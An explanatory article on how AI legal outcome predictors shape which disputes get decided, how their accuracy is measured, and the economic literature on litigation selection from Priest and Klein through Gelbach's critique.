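# How AI outcome predictions change which cases are decided, and what that does to measured accuracy

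## How a forecast can change the cases it is later judged on

An outcome predictor is a statistical or AI model that estimates the probability of each possible outcome of a legal case. Lawyers, insurers and investors use these models to help decide whether to sue, how much to offer and when to give up. Those decisions help determine which cases courts rule on, and court rulings are the main evidence of how accurate a model's forecasts were.

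Suppose a homeowner blames a roofer for $80,000 of water damage. The homeowner's lawyer enters the claim into an outcome predictor, which gives the homeowner a 90% chance of winning. The lawyer passes the figure on to the roofer's insurer, the insurer pays $70,000, and the homeowner drops the claim. A judge might have accepted the roofer's reading of an exclusion clause in the contract, and the real chance might have been closer to 50%, in which case the insurer paid far too much. No court ruled on the claim, so nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

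A single ruling is also weak evidence of whether a 90% forecast was accurate, because the forecast allows for a loss one time in ten. Testing it takes rulings in many disputes with similar forecasts. But if insurers tend to pay when they see 90%, those disputes will tend to end without a ruling. The disputes that still reach a ruling are those in which one side did not believe the forecast or had information the model lacked, or in which the forecast was too close to 50% to prompt a settlement. Any later figure for the predictor's accuracy is based on these disputes.

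### From grievance to judgment

Here, a dispute is any disagreement that could become a lawsuit, whether or not anyone files one. Many disputes end after someone consults a lawyer, without a lawsuit. In the United States, lawyers who act for injured people often take a share of the award instead of an hourly fee, so they earn nothing if they lose. A low forecast gives them a reason to decline a case, and a dispute that ends this way leaves no court record. Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* suggested in 2023 that widespread prediction could cut the number of cases that reach court, especially among lawyers who work on commission.

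Litigation funders, companies that pay for other people's lawsuits in return for part of the proceeds, screen cases in the same way. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Helps Litigation Funders Mine Court Dockets for Legal Gold* (2024), Maurice Power, chief executive of the British funder Apex Litigation Finance, said his firm's model is mostly a way to spot cases to avoid. In mass torts, where thousands of people may sue over one product, AI helps law firms and funders weed out weak claims early, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Shaking Up the Mass Tort Industry* (2026).

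Forecasts also add to the cases that courts decide. Ashley Fetyko, a lawyer who defends insurers, says that plaintiffs' firms use AI to flag the cases most likely to end in a "nuclear" verdict (usually $10 million or more) and then concentrate their resources on those cases. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026), which reports this remark, also says that AI has made it cheaper to build cases that once would not have justified the legal expense. Some funders look for lawsuits already under way. Legalist, an American funder, uses an algorithm to search court records by court, judge and type of case, then writes to the plaintiffs' lawyers. A plaintiff with a funder's money can afford to turn down a low offer, so a case that would have settled for a small sum may go on to a ruling.

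A lawsuit in an American federal court starts when the plaintiff files a complaint, pays a fee and serves a copy on the defendant (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). A defendant who never responds loses by default, and the court enters judgment without weighing the merits. In England and Wales, 94% of the 368,000 civil judgments that courts issued between April and June 2026 were default judgments (Law Gazette, 2026). In the same three months, plaintiffs lodged 571,250 new claims, defendants contested 82,000 claims, and 12,000 claims went to trial (Legal Futures, *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*, 2026). That is about one trial for every 48 new claims, but the ratio is only a rough guide to the odds of a trial, because most of the claims tried that spring were lodged the year before or earlier. The median small claim took 41 weeks to reach trial, and the median larger claim took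 almost 56.

A default judgment counts here as a decided case, meaning one that ends in a court ruling rather than a settlement or withdrawal, but it is a poor test of a forecast about the merits. Money claims made up 85% of the 454,000 claims in the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, and a model could score well on many of them simply by predicting that the defendant will not reply. A forecast can also change which cases end in default, because a debtor who learns that a defence has a fair chance may file one and contest the claim.

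Defendants who do respond often begin with a motion to dismiss, arguing, for instance, that the complaint states no claim the law recognises or that the plaintiff has suffered no harm connected with the matter. If the judge agrees, the case may end there. If not, the two sides exchange documents and testimony (discovery), and either may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not genuinely disputed. Motions cost money, so a defendant who sees a 20% chance of success may not file one. A plaintiff who sees that the other side's motion has an 80% chance may settle before the judge rules. Judges therefore rule on a selected set of motions, which matters because some commercial predictors forecast rulings on motions rather than the final outcome of the case.

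The parties can settle before filing, during the trial, while the jury is deliberating or even after the verdict, according to the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial*, and the agreement does not usually state who was right. It may cover only part of the dispute and leave the rest to the court. Some mediators now use a predictor's probabilities in negotiations to move both sides towards a realistic figure. But attorneys in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that clients who consult AI on their own come away with unrealistic expectations, which makes cases harder to resolve.

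A forecast can even lead a plaintiff to turn down a large offer and go to trial. *JuryBall*, a 2024 book by three trial lawyers, describes a victim of child sexual abuse in New Mexico who was offered $15 million. The legal team tested versions of its arguments on online mock juries, and the results suggested that even a poor outcome at trial would bring at least $77 million. The team refused the offer, and the real jury awarded $485 million. Insurance Journal's *The Big Data/AI ‘Revolution’ Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026) retells the story from the book. The lawyers who wrote it have a method to promote, so the book is likely to feature their successes. Still, without the forecast the plaintiff might well have taken the $15 million, and there would have been no verdict to measure any forecast against.

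Estimates of how many cases settle vary widely. Patrick Ip, chief executive of the prediction company Theo Ai, puts settlements at nearly 97% of cases in SiliconANGLE's *Legal AI startup Theo Ai lands $3.4M* (2025), a figure that seems to count every case without a trial as a settlement. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) sampled 102,721 American civil cases and read the outcomes from the filings. They found that 34% settled, plaintiffs won 22% and plaintiffs lost 44%. "Lost" includes any dismissal that ended the case, whether on procedural grounds or on the merits. A private deal that appears in the court file only as a dismissal could be counted as a loss, so the true share of settlements may be higher than 34%, though it is unlikely to be anywhere near 97%.

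### What an outcome predictor takes in and gives out

Commercial vendors keep most of their methods private, so the model that Lera and colleagues built is a better example of how these forecasts are made. Each time someone files a document, it makes a new forecast from 98 features of the case as it stood that day. Some are basic facts, such as the area of law, the type of court, who is suing whom and which motions are pending. Others come from the text of the filings, which the software converts into lists of numbers. It then finds the earlier cases with the closest numbers and records how often plaintiffs won them. The remaining features cover the track records of the judge and the law firms. The model outputs the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, which add up to 100%.

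Pre/Dicta, an American company whose customers include insurers and law firms, bases its models on 15 million past federal cases, with 50 to 100 data points for each. The models concentrate on characteristics of those involved, such as the judge's education, net worth and political affiliation, the size of the law firms, and the defendant's industry. "We don't look at the law or the facts," its chief executive, Dan Rabinowitz, told Axios. Users can enter the docket number of a filed case or the details of a dispute not yet filed. The company claims 85% accuracy on motions to dismiss, according to LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025). Two years earlier, Rabinowitz had put the figure at 86%, and at 81% for newly appointed judges.

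Theo Ai also advertises 85%, but its figure comes from a benchmark on the cases of one customer, Mustang Litigation Funding, which uses the software for personal injury claims. The company compares this with an estimated 60% to 65% for human judgment. SiliconANGLE's report doesn't include the number of cases or what counted as a correct answer. A funder's cases are also unlikely to be representative of lawsuits in general, because funders choose which cases to fund.

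Funders were cautious about AI predictions when Bloomberg Government spoke to them in March 2024. Settlement amounts are often confidential, so the training data often lacks the figure funders most want. Power called the available data quite poor, and David Perla of Burford Capital, a large funder that was testing AI on its own closed cases, said that "you still have to read the case". AI models have improved enormously since then, but that does not make confidential settlement amounts available.

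### Five ways to score a forecast

Accuracy is the share of forecasts in which the outcome rated most likely is the one that happened. If a tool predicts the outcomes of 100 motions and gets 85 right, its accuracy is 85%.

That number means little without the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the set of cases. If judges grant 60 motions out of 100, anyone who answers "granted" every time will be right 60% of the time. Axios reports that in suits against corporations, judges appointed by Democrats dismiss 59% of the time and judges appointed by Republicans 58%. If the same holds for the motions behind Pre/Dicta's 86%, the software beats a constant guess by roughly 27 percentage points, compared with 36 points over a coin toss. Lera and colleagues report that their own model picked the right one of three outcomes 61% of the time, while always answering "settlement" would have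 been right 45% of the time.

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated tool gives the plaintiff a 90% chance in each of 100 disputes, the plaintiff should win about 90 of them. When Lera and colleagues' model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, that outcome occurred 95% to 97% of the time, roughly as those probabilities imply. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this, because it counts a forecast of 51% the same as a forecast of 99%.

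The Brier score penalizes misplaced confidence. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the forecast probability that the plaintiff wins and the result, counted as 1 if the plaintiff won and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if the plaintiff wins and 0.81 if the plaintiff loses. Someone who forecasts 50% in every case scores 0.25 whatever the results.

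AUC (area under the curve) measures how well forecasts rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case the plaintiff won has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case the plaintiff lost, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two won cases had forecasts of 80% and 60%, and two lost cases had forecasts of 70% and 30%. Three of the four pairs of won and lost cases are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Dividing every forecast by ten would leave the AUC at 0.75 but make the forecasts badly calibrated, so a good ranking doesn't guarantee that plaintiffs win 90% of the cases forecast at 90%.

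All five require cases with known outcomes, so each can change when the set of cases changes, even if the predictor's code stays the same.

### Three effects of a forecast

The roofer's insurer shows the first effect, which is that a forecast can change which cases are decided. The forecast kept the dispute over the roof from reaching a ruling, without changing how a judge would have ruled. The result is a selection effect, meaning that the cases observed differ from all the cases of interest because of how they came to be observed. Statisticians use the term selective labels for data in which the true outcome is recorded only for cases that earlier choices let through. Courts decided a selected set of cases long before software existed, since on one well-known theory mostly close cases go to trial. Outcome predictors now add to that selection.

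A forecast can also change how a given case comes out. With the *JuryBall* method, lawyers test one version of their argument on a group of mock jurors, at less than $60 per juror, then test another version on a new group, and continue until they find the strongest one. By the time of the trial, the early forecasts apply to arguments the lawyers have since changed. Pre/Dicta's software helps users choose counsel and courts by letting them change the law firm, judge or venue while holding the rest of the case constant. If a plaintiff sees a 40% chance of winning in one court, files in another and wins, the 40% was not necessarily wrong. Switching firms may not affect the outcome, however, because a firm's high success rate may come from the cases it accepts. Preparation can also fail. In a Massachusetts brain-injury trial described by Insurance Journal, the plaintiff's team had detailed data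 on every potential juror, but the jury awarded less than a tenth of what the team had asked for.

The third effect is slower and concerns the law applied in later cases. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, higher courts' rulings bind lower courts, so courts make law partly by deciding the disputes people bring. A tenant might argue, for the first time, that a landlord's rent-setting software breaks an old consumer statute. A model trained on past cases, with no similar claim that succeeded, would give the tenant a low probability of winning, and several lawyers might decline the case. No appeal court would then rule on the argument, the law would stay the same, and the next model would learn from the same past cases. It is hard to establish how often this happens because claims that no lawyer takes don't appear in court records.

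The three effects can occur together. In the New Mexico case, the mock juries both led to a trial and shaped the arguments that the real jury heard, so the $485 million is not a clean test of the $77 million forecast. But the effects call for different remedies. The second and third change the outcomes or the rules that produce them. The first leaves every potential ruling unchanged but prevents some from being observed. It is the main subject from here on.

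## The Priest-Klein model of which disputes go to trial

The theory that mostly close cases go to trial comes from George Priest and Benjamin Klein. In the early 1970s, William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould had worked out when two sides with different expectations will fail to settle. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein added an explanation of where those different expectations come from. From this they predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will tend to win half of all trials, whatever the legal standard.

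Priest and Klein used graphs and simulations to argue for their claims but did not prove them mathematically. Lee and Klerman (2016) provided the proofs 32 years later in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, showing that some of the original claims are much better supported than others.

### Two estimates of the same case

The Priest-Klein model places every dispute at a point, y, on a line that measures how strongly the facts favour the plaintiff. The decision standard, y∗, is also a point on this line. The court sees y without error and rules for the plaintiff if y is greater than y∗, and for the defendant otherwise. The result of a trial is therefore fixed in advance, and only the parties are uncertain about it.

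*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a driver who causes an accident on a road with a 30 mph speed limit. The driver's true speed is y, and y∗ is 30. Nobody knows the true speed, but the driver remembers a glance at the speedometer, the victim has an impression of how fast the car was going, and both can consult the witnesses and the physical evidence.

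The plaintiff's estimate is y_p = y + ε_p and the defendant's is y_d = y + ε_d. The errors ε_p and ε_d are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with the same standard deviation, σ. About two thirds of estimates fall within one σ of the true value, y. In the accident example, σ is 5 mph.

Each side knows that its estimate may be wrong, so it works out a probability that the true y is above the standard:

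P_p = Φ((y_p − y∗)/σ)

P_d = Φ((y_d − y∗)/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50%. P_p is the plaintiff's estimate of the probability that the plaintiff wins, and P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same probability.

If the victim's estimate is 30 mph and the driver's is 25, one σ lower, then P_p is 50% and P_d is 16%, a difference of 34 percentage points. If both estimates are 10 mph (two σ) lower, at 20 and 15, the gap in speed is still 5 mph, but P_p is 2.3% and P_d is 0.1%, a difference of about 2 points. The difference is also small well above the limit, where a victim who estimates 45 mph and a driver who estimates 40 both think the victim is almost certain to win. The two sides seriously disagree about the outcome only when their estimates are near the standard.

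### When no settlement suits both sides

Let J be the damages the defendant pays after losing at trial. C_p and C_d are what a trial costs the plaintiff and the defendant, and S_p and S_d are what it costs each of them to settle. A plaintiff who cares only about the average result will accept no less than P_p × J − C_p + S_p. The defendant will pay no more than P_d × J + C_d − S_d. If the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, the case goes to trial. Writing C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs, that condition becomes:

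P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

The right-hand side, K for short, is the extra cost of a trial over a settlement, as a share of the damages.

Say the victim claims $90,000, and each side would spend $17,000 on a trial or $2,000 on a settlement. K is the $30,000 they would save between them by settling, divided by $90,000, or one third. If the victim estimates 30 mph and the driver estimates 25, the victim wants at least $30,000 and the driver will pay at most about $29,300, so they go to trial. If the victim estimates 45 mph and the driver estimates 40, the victim wants at least $74,900 and the driver will pay up to $103,000, so they can settle for an amount in between.

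At 20 and 15 mph, the victim's minimum is about minus $13,000, because a trial would cost the victim far more than it is likely to bring in. A driver who realised this could refuse to pay anything. But Priest and Klein assume that every plaintiff can credibly threaten to go to trial, so in their model the driver still pays. They also assume that the two sides always settle if some figure would suit both, although people who bargain hard sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

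With K at one third, a dispute that lies exactly on the standard has a 22% chance of going to trial. The chance falls to about 4% at two σ from the standard and to under half a percent at three σ. So most close cases settle, but they are much more likely to reach trial than disputes far from the standard. A dispute above the standard is as likely to reach trial as one the same distance below it.

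This selection effect depends on trials costing more than settlements. If K were zero, the parties would go to trial whenever the plaintiff was more optimistic than the defendant. That happens half the time, wherever the dispute lies on the line, so the cases at trial would be a random sample of disputes.

The prediction of 50% follows from the symmetry, but only when the parties' errors are small. Imagine that disputes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the decision standard is at 1. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win 16%. With K at one third, the model gives approximately these results:

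| Size of the parties' errors (σ) | Disputes that go to trial | Plaintiff win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 41% |

As the errors shrink, fewer disputes go to trial, and those that do lie closer to the standard. In a narrow enough band around the standard, about as many disputes lie above it as below it, even when most disputes lie well below. The plaintiff win rate therefore approaches 50%, but slowly. When only 3% of disputes go to trial, it is still 9 points below 50%.

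### Five claims, proved and unproved

People often use "the Priest-Klein hypothesis" for several different claims. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, separate five of them.

The trial selection hypothesis says that the disputes that go to trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. Lee and Klerman prove it for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and positive everywhere on the real line, assuming K is greater than zero.

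The fifty-percent limit hypothesis is that the plaintiff win rate approaches exactly 50% as the parties' errors shrink towards zero. To prove it, Lee and Klerman measure each dispute's distance from the standard in units of σ, so that z = (y − y∗)/σ. Let Π(z) be the chance that a dispute at distance z goes to trial, and let g be the density of disputes along the line. The plaintiff win rate is then:

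∫ Π(z) g(y∗ + σz) dz over z > 0, divided by the same integral over all z

As σ shrinks, g(y∗ + σz) approaches g(y∗), a constant that cancels out. That leaves only Π, which is symmetrical, so half of it lies above zero whatever the distribution of disputes. The proof requires that both sides have the same amount at stake and that the distribution has no gap or jump at the standard itself, though gaps elsewhere don't matter. The result is a limit as σ approaches zero, because when σ is exactly zero there are no trials and so no win rate.

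Without a smooth distribution, the 50% rate may not hold. In *Litigated Cases*, Schweizer built a version of the model in which case strength moves in steps and found that the 50% rate holds only if the defendant's degree of fault is uniformly distributed.

*The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach 2016) also points out a mistake in the original formulas for P_p and P_d, which leave out how common strong and weak cases are. If almost all drivers in such lawsuits had kept to the speed limit, a victim who estimated 31 mph ought to suspect that the estimate was too high. Lee and Klerman defend the formulas as a reasonable description of people who don't know the mix of strong and weak cases. They also prove that the limit in this hypothesis is the same for people who do know, so the mistake does not affect the hypothesis.

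The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is more relevant to courts with a substantial number of trials. Under this hypothesis, the plaintiff win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. In the table, the rate rises from 16% to 23%, 31% and 41%, as the hypothesis predicts. Lee and Klerman prove that the hypothesis holds once the errors are small enough, provided the stakes are equal and the rate for all disputes isn't already 50%. For larger errors, they can guarantee it only under the original formulas, and only if the distribution of disputes is both symmetrical and log-concave, since neither property is enough alone. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never bends upwards, which is true of a bell curve.

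The asymmetric stakes hypothesis covers disputes in which one party has more at stake than the other. A manufacturer that loses a product liability case pays the damages and may also face more lawsuits or harm to its reputation. Suppose a plaintiff's victory costs the defendant J and brings the plaintiff αJ. The case then goes to trial if αP_p − P_d > K. Lee and Klerman prove that, as the parties' errors shrink, the plaintiff's win rate at trial approaches a limit below 50% if the defendant has more at stake (α < 1) and above 50% if the plaintiff does (α > 1).

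A patent holder may have more at stake than the company it sues, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would also free every other infringer. In an extreme case, a win might be worth one and a half times as much to the patent holder as it would cost the infringer. If K is one third, they will go to trial even when both are certain the patent holder will win, because the infringer will not pay enough for the patent holder to settle. Once α is above 1 + K, the plaintiff win rate goes to 100% in the limit.

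Under the last of the five, the no inferences hypothesis, selection is so strong that the plaintiff win rate reveals nothing about the law or the judges. This is generally false, even in Priest and Klein's own model. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that selection is only partial, so the win rate still provides some information. For the disputes in the table, lowering the standard from 1 to 0 helps plaintiffs. If every dispute went to trial, their win rate would rise from 16% to 50%. With selection, their win rate at trial rises from 31% to 50% when σ is 0.5, and from 41% to 50% when σ is 0.2. The change in the law is still visible but looks smaller than it was.

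Klerman and Lee find that, for a wide range of plausible distributions, a sufficiently large shift in favour of plaintiffs raises the win rate enough to detect in samples of reasonable size. A change in the amount of damages has no such predictable effect. Gelbach thinks they are too optimistic. Their proof for the Priest-Klein model assumes that the distribution of case strength is log-concave, which nobody can check because that distribution can't be observed. Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, for example, is almost impossible to tell from a bell curve by eye, yet it is not log-concave. The assumption would therefore be hard to verify, but the result may hold without it. Gelbach's more damaging objection is a counterexample from a different kind of model.

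### How far real courts are from the limit

Priest and Klein believed that American courts were close to the limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial, which they took to mean that 99% settled. But judges also end many cases without a settlement or a trial, by granting motions to dismiss or for summary judgment. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and outside the United States it is often 20% or less. Lera and colleagues found a settlement rate of 34% in American court filings, which is lower than the usual American estimate.

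Priest and Klein also set K at one third because American injury lawyers usually take a third of what the client wins. But these lawyers take a third of a settlement too, so the fee adds nothing to the difference between C and S. An estimate based on the fee also omits the defendant's costs.

Even a settlement rate of 99% would not have been good evidence that the parties' errors were tiny, because high trial costs also make people settle. In the first row of the table, the parties' errors are as large as the whole spread of disputes, and 87% still settle, but the plaintiff win rate is only 23%. Klerman and Lee conclude that the limiting results are "likely to be empirically irrelevant". That seems right about the exact 50% result. In a court system with enough trials to study, people still make sizeable errors, so the shape of the distribution matters.

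### When one side knows more

In the Priest-Klein model, both sides are equally good at judging the case. While Priest and Klein were developing it, economists were working on models in which one side has private information. In Lucian Bebchuk's version, also published in 1984, the defendant knows the true probability of losing. The plaintiff knows only how common each probability is among defendants, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Economists call this a screening model because the demand separates defendants who accept it from those who refuse.

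Steven Shavell of Harvard later used a simple version with two kinds of defendant. In a hypothetical example, a patient sues a surgeon for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. Half of the surgeons in such cases made a mistake and would lose at trial 80% of the time. The other half were careful and would lose 20% of the time. Each surgeon knows which kind they are, but the patient can't tell.

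A trial costs a surgeon who made a mistake $90,000 on average ($10,000 in costs plus an 80% chance of paying $100,000). It costs a careful surgeon $30,000. If the patient demands $30,000, every surgeon pays. If the patient demands $90,000, the surgeons who made a mistake pay and the careful ones refuse and go to trial, where the patient gets $10,000 on average after costs. The higher demand brings in $50,000 on average, so the patient chooses it. Only careful surgeons then go to trial, and they win 80% of the time.

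Patients would have won 50% of trials if every dispute had been tried. They win only 20% of the actual trials, so selection here moves the win rate away from 50%. The result reverses if the patient has the private information and the surgeon makes the offer. The surgeon offers $10,000, patients with weak claims accept it, and patients with strong claims go to trial and win 80% of the time.

Keith Hylton, a law professor, showed in 1993 that the better-informed side generally wins more often in a model of this type. Shavell (1996) went further in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, showing that the plaintiff win rate at trial can be any figure, and that the settled cases could have had any other rate if they had gone to trial. In the surgeon example, if the careful surgeons' chance of losing rises from 20% to 35%, the win rate at trial becomes 35%. These results contradict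 the bias hypothesis but don't refute the fifty-percent limit hypothesis, because the uninformed side's errors in these models never shrink to zero.

In signalling models, which began with work by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, the informed side makes the offer and the other side tries to judge the strength of the case from it. The chance of a trial rises steadily as the informed side's case gets stronger, with no sharp cutoff between disputes that settle and those that go to trial. Gelbach gives the formula for a version in which defendants are informed. If the two sides' trial costs total a fifth of the damages, a defendant with an 80% chance of losing goes to trial 63% of the time, and one with a 20% chance goes to trial 98% of the time.

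These models and the Priest-Klein model therefore make different predictions about which disputes reach court. In the Priest-Klein model, a driver who was doing 15 mph settles cheaply because the victim also has evidence that the car was slow. In these models, a surgeon who did nothing wrong can end up at trial, even though the case is not close, because the surgeon cannot convince the patient of that beforehand.

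Gelbach's counterexample on legal change is also a screening model and uses the surgeon's figures. This time, a third of surgeons have a 20% chance of losing at trial, a third have a 50% chance and a third have an 80% chance. The patient does best by demanding $90,000, which only the last group pays. The other two groups go to trial, and patients win 35% of those trials. Then the law changes in favour of patients, and three quarters of the surgeons in the lowest group move up to a 50% chance of losing. The middle group is now large enough that the patient does better by demanding $60,000, which both the middle and highest groups pay. Only the surgeons with a 20% chance of losing still go to trial. The win rate at trial falls from 35% to 20%, although patients would now win 57.5% of disputes if every dispute were tried, up from 50%.

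Klerman and Lee answer that their result covers changes that are sufficiently favourable to plaintiffs, and they do discuss the exception. Gelbach replies that this condition comes close to assuming that selection is too weak to matter. Gelbach has the stronger argument here, because a researcher who sees a win rate fall can't tell from the win rate alone whether the law became harsher on plaintiffs or plaintiffs lowered their settlement demands.

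### When both sides know something

The assumption that one side knows everything and the other nothing is extreme. When a dismissed employee sues for discrimination, the employee knows more about how the supervisor behaved, and the employer knows more about how other staff performed. But the employer can interview the supervisor, and the employee has some idea of how colleagues performed, so their information overlaps. Klerman and colleagues went back to the Priest-Klein model, in which both sides have imperfect evidence about the same facts, and added the bargaining that it lacked.

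In their first version, the plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and the defendant learns something from its size. Close cases are still the most likely to go to trial, but plaintiffs win 68% of trials in a simulation where the court makes no errors. Plaintiffs with weak evidence ask for a small sum that every defendant will pay, roughly what the defendant would save in trial costs, so most weak cases settle. The cases left for trial mostly favor the plaintiff slightly.

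The plaintiff win rate at trial depends on how reliable the court is. If plaintiffs below the standard still win a third of the time, they have a reason to go to trial, and the overall win rate is 78% to 80%. If plaintiffs above the standard also lose a third of the time, the overall rate is 55% to 59%. When the defendant makes the offer, the pattern reverses and plaintiffs win less than half of trials. When each side is equally likely to make the offer, and costs and court errors are the same for both, the rate returns to 50%.

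In the second version, each side sends a sealed figure to a third party. If the plaintiff's demand is no higher than the defendant's offer, they settle at the midpoint. This game has many equilibria. If the two sides are equally aggressive and have equal costs, close cases go to trial and the win rate can be 50%. If one side is more aggressive, the rate can be far from 50%.

Close cases can even be the most likely to settle in a model with the same sealed figures but different information. In *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman 2003), each side holds a separate piece of the evidence. In the version about liability, each piece is a number between 0 and 1, and the plaintiff's true chance of winning is the average of the two. Gelbach shows that a case in this model goes to trial when the plaintiff's number exceeds the defendant's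 by more than 6c − 1, where c is each side's trial cost as a share of the damages.

When c is 0.3, a case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's number is more than 0.8 above the defendant's. The plaintiff's number must then be very high and the defendant's very low, which puts the true chance of winning between 40% and 60%. Only close cases go to trial, as in Priest and Klein. When c is 0.05, every case goes to trial unless the plaintiff's number is at least 0.7 below the defendant's. Only close cases then settle, with true chances between 35% and 65%, and all of the one-sided cases go to trial. Plaintiffs win 50% of trials at either value of c, because the stronger cases balance the weaker ones.

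### Gelbach's general result

Gelbach describes all of these models using the same three parts. The first is how the two sides' beliefs about the plaintiff's chances vary across disputes. The second is a rule that gives the probability of a trial for each pair of beliefs. The third is the plaintiff's actual chance of winning for each pair. Gelbach calls this the reduced form of a model because it leaves out how the parties formed their beliefs and how they bargained.

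The main theorem is that a generalised Priest-Klein model can reproduce the reduced form of any other model. The generalised model lets K and α vary between disputes and places no restrictions on the parties' errors. Bebchuk's and Shavell's models then become special cases. The 50% prediction therefore comes from Priest and Klein's extra assumptions about errors, costs and stakes, not from their basic framework of estimates and a trial condition.

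Gelbach also shows that accurate beliefs and equal stakes are not enough to produce a win rate of 50%. Suppose that in nearly every dispute both sides know who would win, so they settle. In one dispute in a thousand, each side is certain that it would win, and they go to trial. If the defendant is right in 90% of these disputes, plaintiffs win 10% of trials. They would still win 10% if only one dispute in a million involved such a disagreement. If plaintiffs would have won 40% of the time had every dispute gone to trial, selection has moved the win rate away from 50%.

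This is consistent with Lee and Klerman's proof. Their model assumes that the two sides' errors are equally large and fall evenly in both directions, so neither side is wrong more often. In Gelbach's example, the litigants' predictions are still accurate, but their errors aren't balanced. Whether real litigants' errors balance out is an empirical question, and there is no obvious reason why they should in disputes such as those between a hospital and a patient who has never sued anyone.

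### What holds in every model

The trial selection hypothesis comes closest to holding everywhere. It is true in the Priest-Klein model, in the screening and signalling models, and in the models with information on both sides. Most of the empirical evidence also points to some selection. There are two special cases without it. Selection disappears from the Priest-Klein model when K is zero, and Klerman and Lee know of one published model without selection, which they wrote with the economist Eric Helland.

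Which cases go to trial differs between models. Close cases do if both sides have similar evidence and trials are expensive, whereas cases that favour the better-informed side do if the other side can't check what it is told. The win rate alone is not enough to tell which is happening. Friedman and Wittman's model gives a 50% win rate even when trials are cheap and one-sided cases go to trial, while Klerman and colleagues' model gives 68% when the cases tried are mostly close. Anyone who tests an outcome predictor on decided cases can therefore expect them to differ from settled cases, but needs evidence about the particular kind of dispute to know how.

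## What the empirical tests of Priest-Klein found

Evidence comparing settled disputes with tried ones is scarce because settled disputes have no verdicts. Most researchers have studied only trials, testing whether plaintiffs win half of them. According to Klerman and Lee, nearly all have found that plaintiffs do not.

This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. The fifty-percent limit hypothesis describes a limit that no real court has reached. Testing the fifty-percent bias hypothesis requires knowing how often plaintiffs would have won if every dispute had gone to trial, which nobody knows when most disputes settle. Both hypotheses also assume equal stakes. Researchers rarely know what a case is worth to each side, so they guess from the type of case. For instance, they may assume that a doctor accused of malpractice has more at stake than the patient because the doctor has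 a reputation to protect.

A win rate of 50% wouldn't confirm the theory either. Stiglitz points out in *The Predictable Court* (2026) that half the cases may have been sure winners and the other half sure losers. For example, a court might hear 100 tenants who want their deposits back, of whom 50 have a receipt and photographs of a spotless flat and 50 have no evidence. Plaintiffs would win 50% of the trials, even though none of the cases was close. The theory concerns each plaintiff's chance of winning when the parties were deciding whether to settle, and a win rate doesn't reveal that.

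The theory is also flexible enough to fit almost any result. In Japan, plaintiffs won about 80% of the judgments over fatal car accidents that J. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato studied in 1989. The two researchers kept the model and looked for differences in legal costs and attitudes to risk that would reconcile it with the figure. They may have been right, but win rates can't test a theory that can be made to fit any of them. Gelbach's theorem about the generalised model makes this problem precise.

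*Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) proposes that researchers testing the model should assume stakes, information and the mix of strong and weak claims don't differ between two kinds of case, unless they have stated in advance a reason to expect a difference. This assumption makes it possible for the model to fail a test, but researchers can't check it, and any verdict on the model depends on it.

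### Malpractice claims and medieval juries

The best way around these problems is to judge settled and tried cases by the same standard. David Studdert and Michelle Mello (2007) had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that settled, and judge whether the patient's care had involved an error. Of the claims with an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. Klerman and Lee, who report these figures, call the study perhaps the best test of the trial selection hypothesis.

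If half of all claims involved an error, error claims would make up only 30% of trials at those trial rates. Trials used to test a predictor would therefore include a much smaller share of strong claims than the insurers' caseload does.

The result fits the screening model in which careful surgeons refuse a high settlement demand and go to court. It also fits the asymmetric stakes hypothesis, since doctors with reputations to protect would settle the claims they might lose. The study can't separate the two explanations. The 10% and 23% also measure selection by medical merit as experts judged it. That is only a proxy for how a court would have ruled, because juries sometimes disagree with experts.

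Courts in thirteenth-century England produced verdicts even in cases that had settled. Victims of crime or their relatives brought most prosecutions, and could take money from the accused to drop the matter. After 1239, judges usually sent the accused to a jury even if the two sides had settled. The trial could go ahead without the prosecutor because the jurors were local people who informed themselves about the facts. In one Bedfordshire case from 1247, John son of Benedict accused Ivo Quarel of wounding him with a hatchet and falsely imprisoning him. They settled, but the jury found Ivo guilty anyway, and Ivo promised the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

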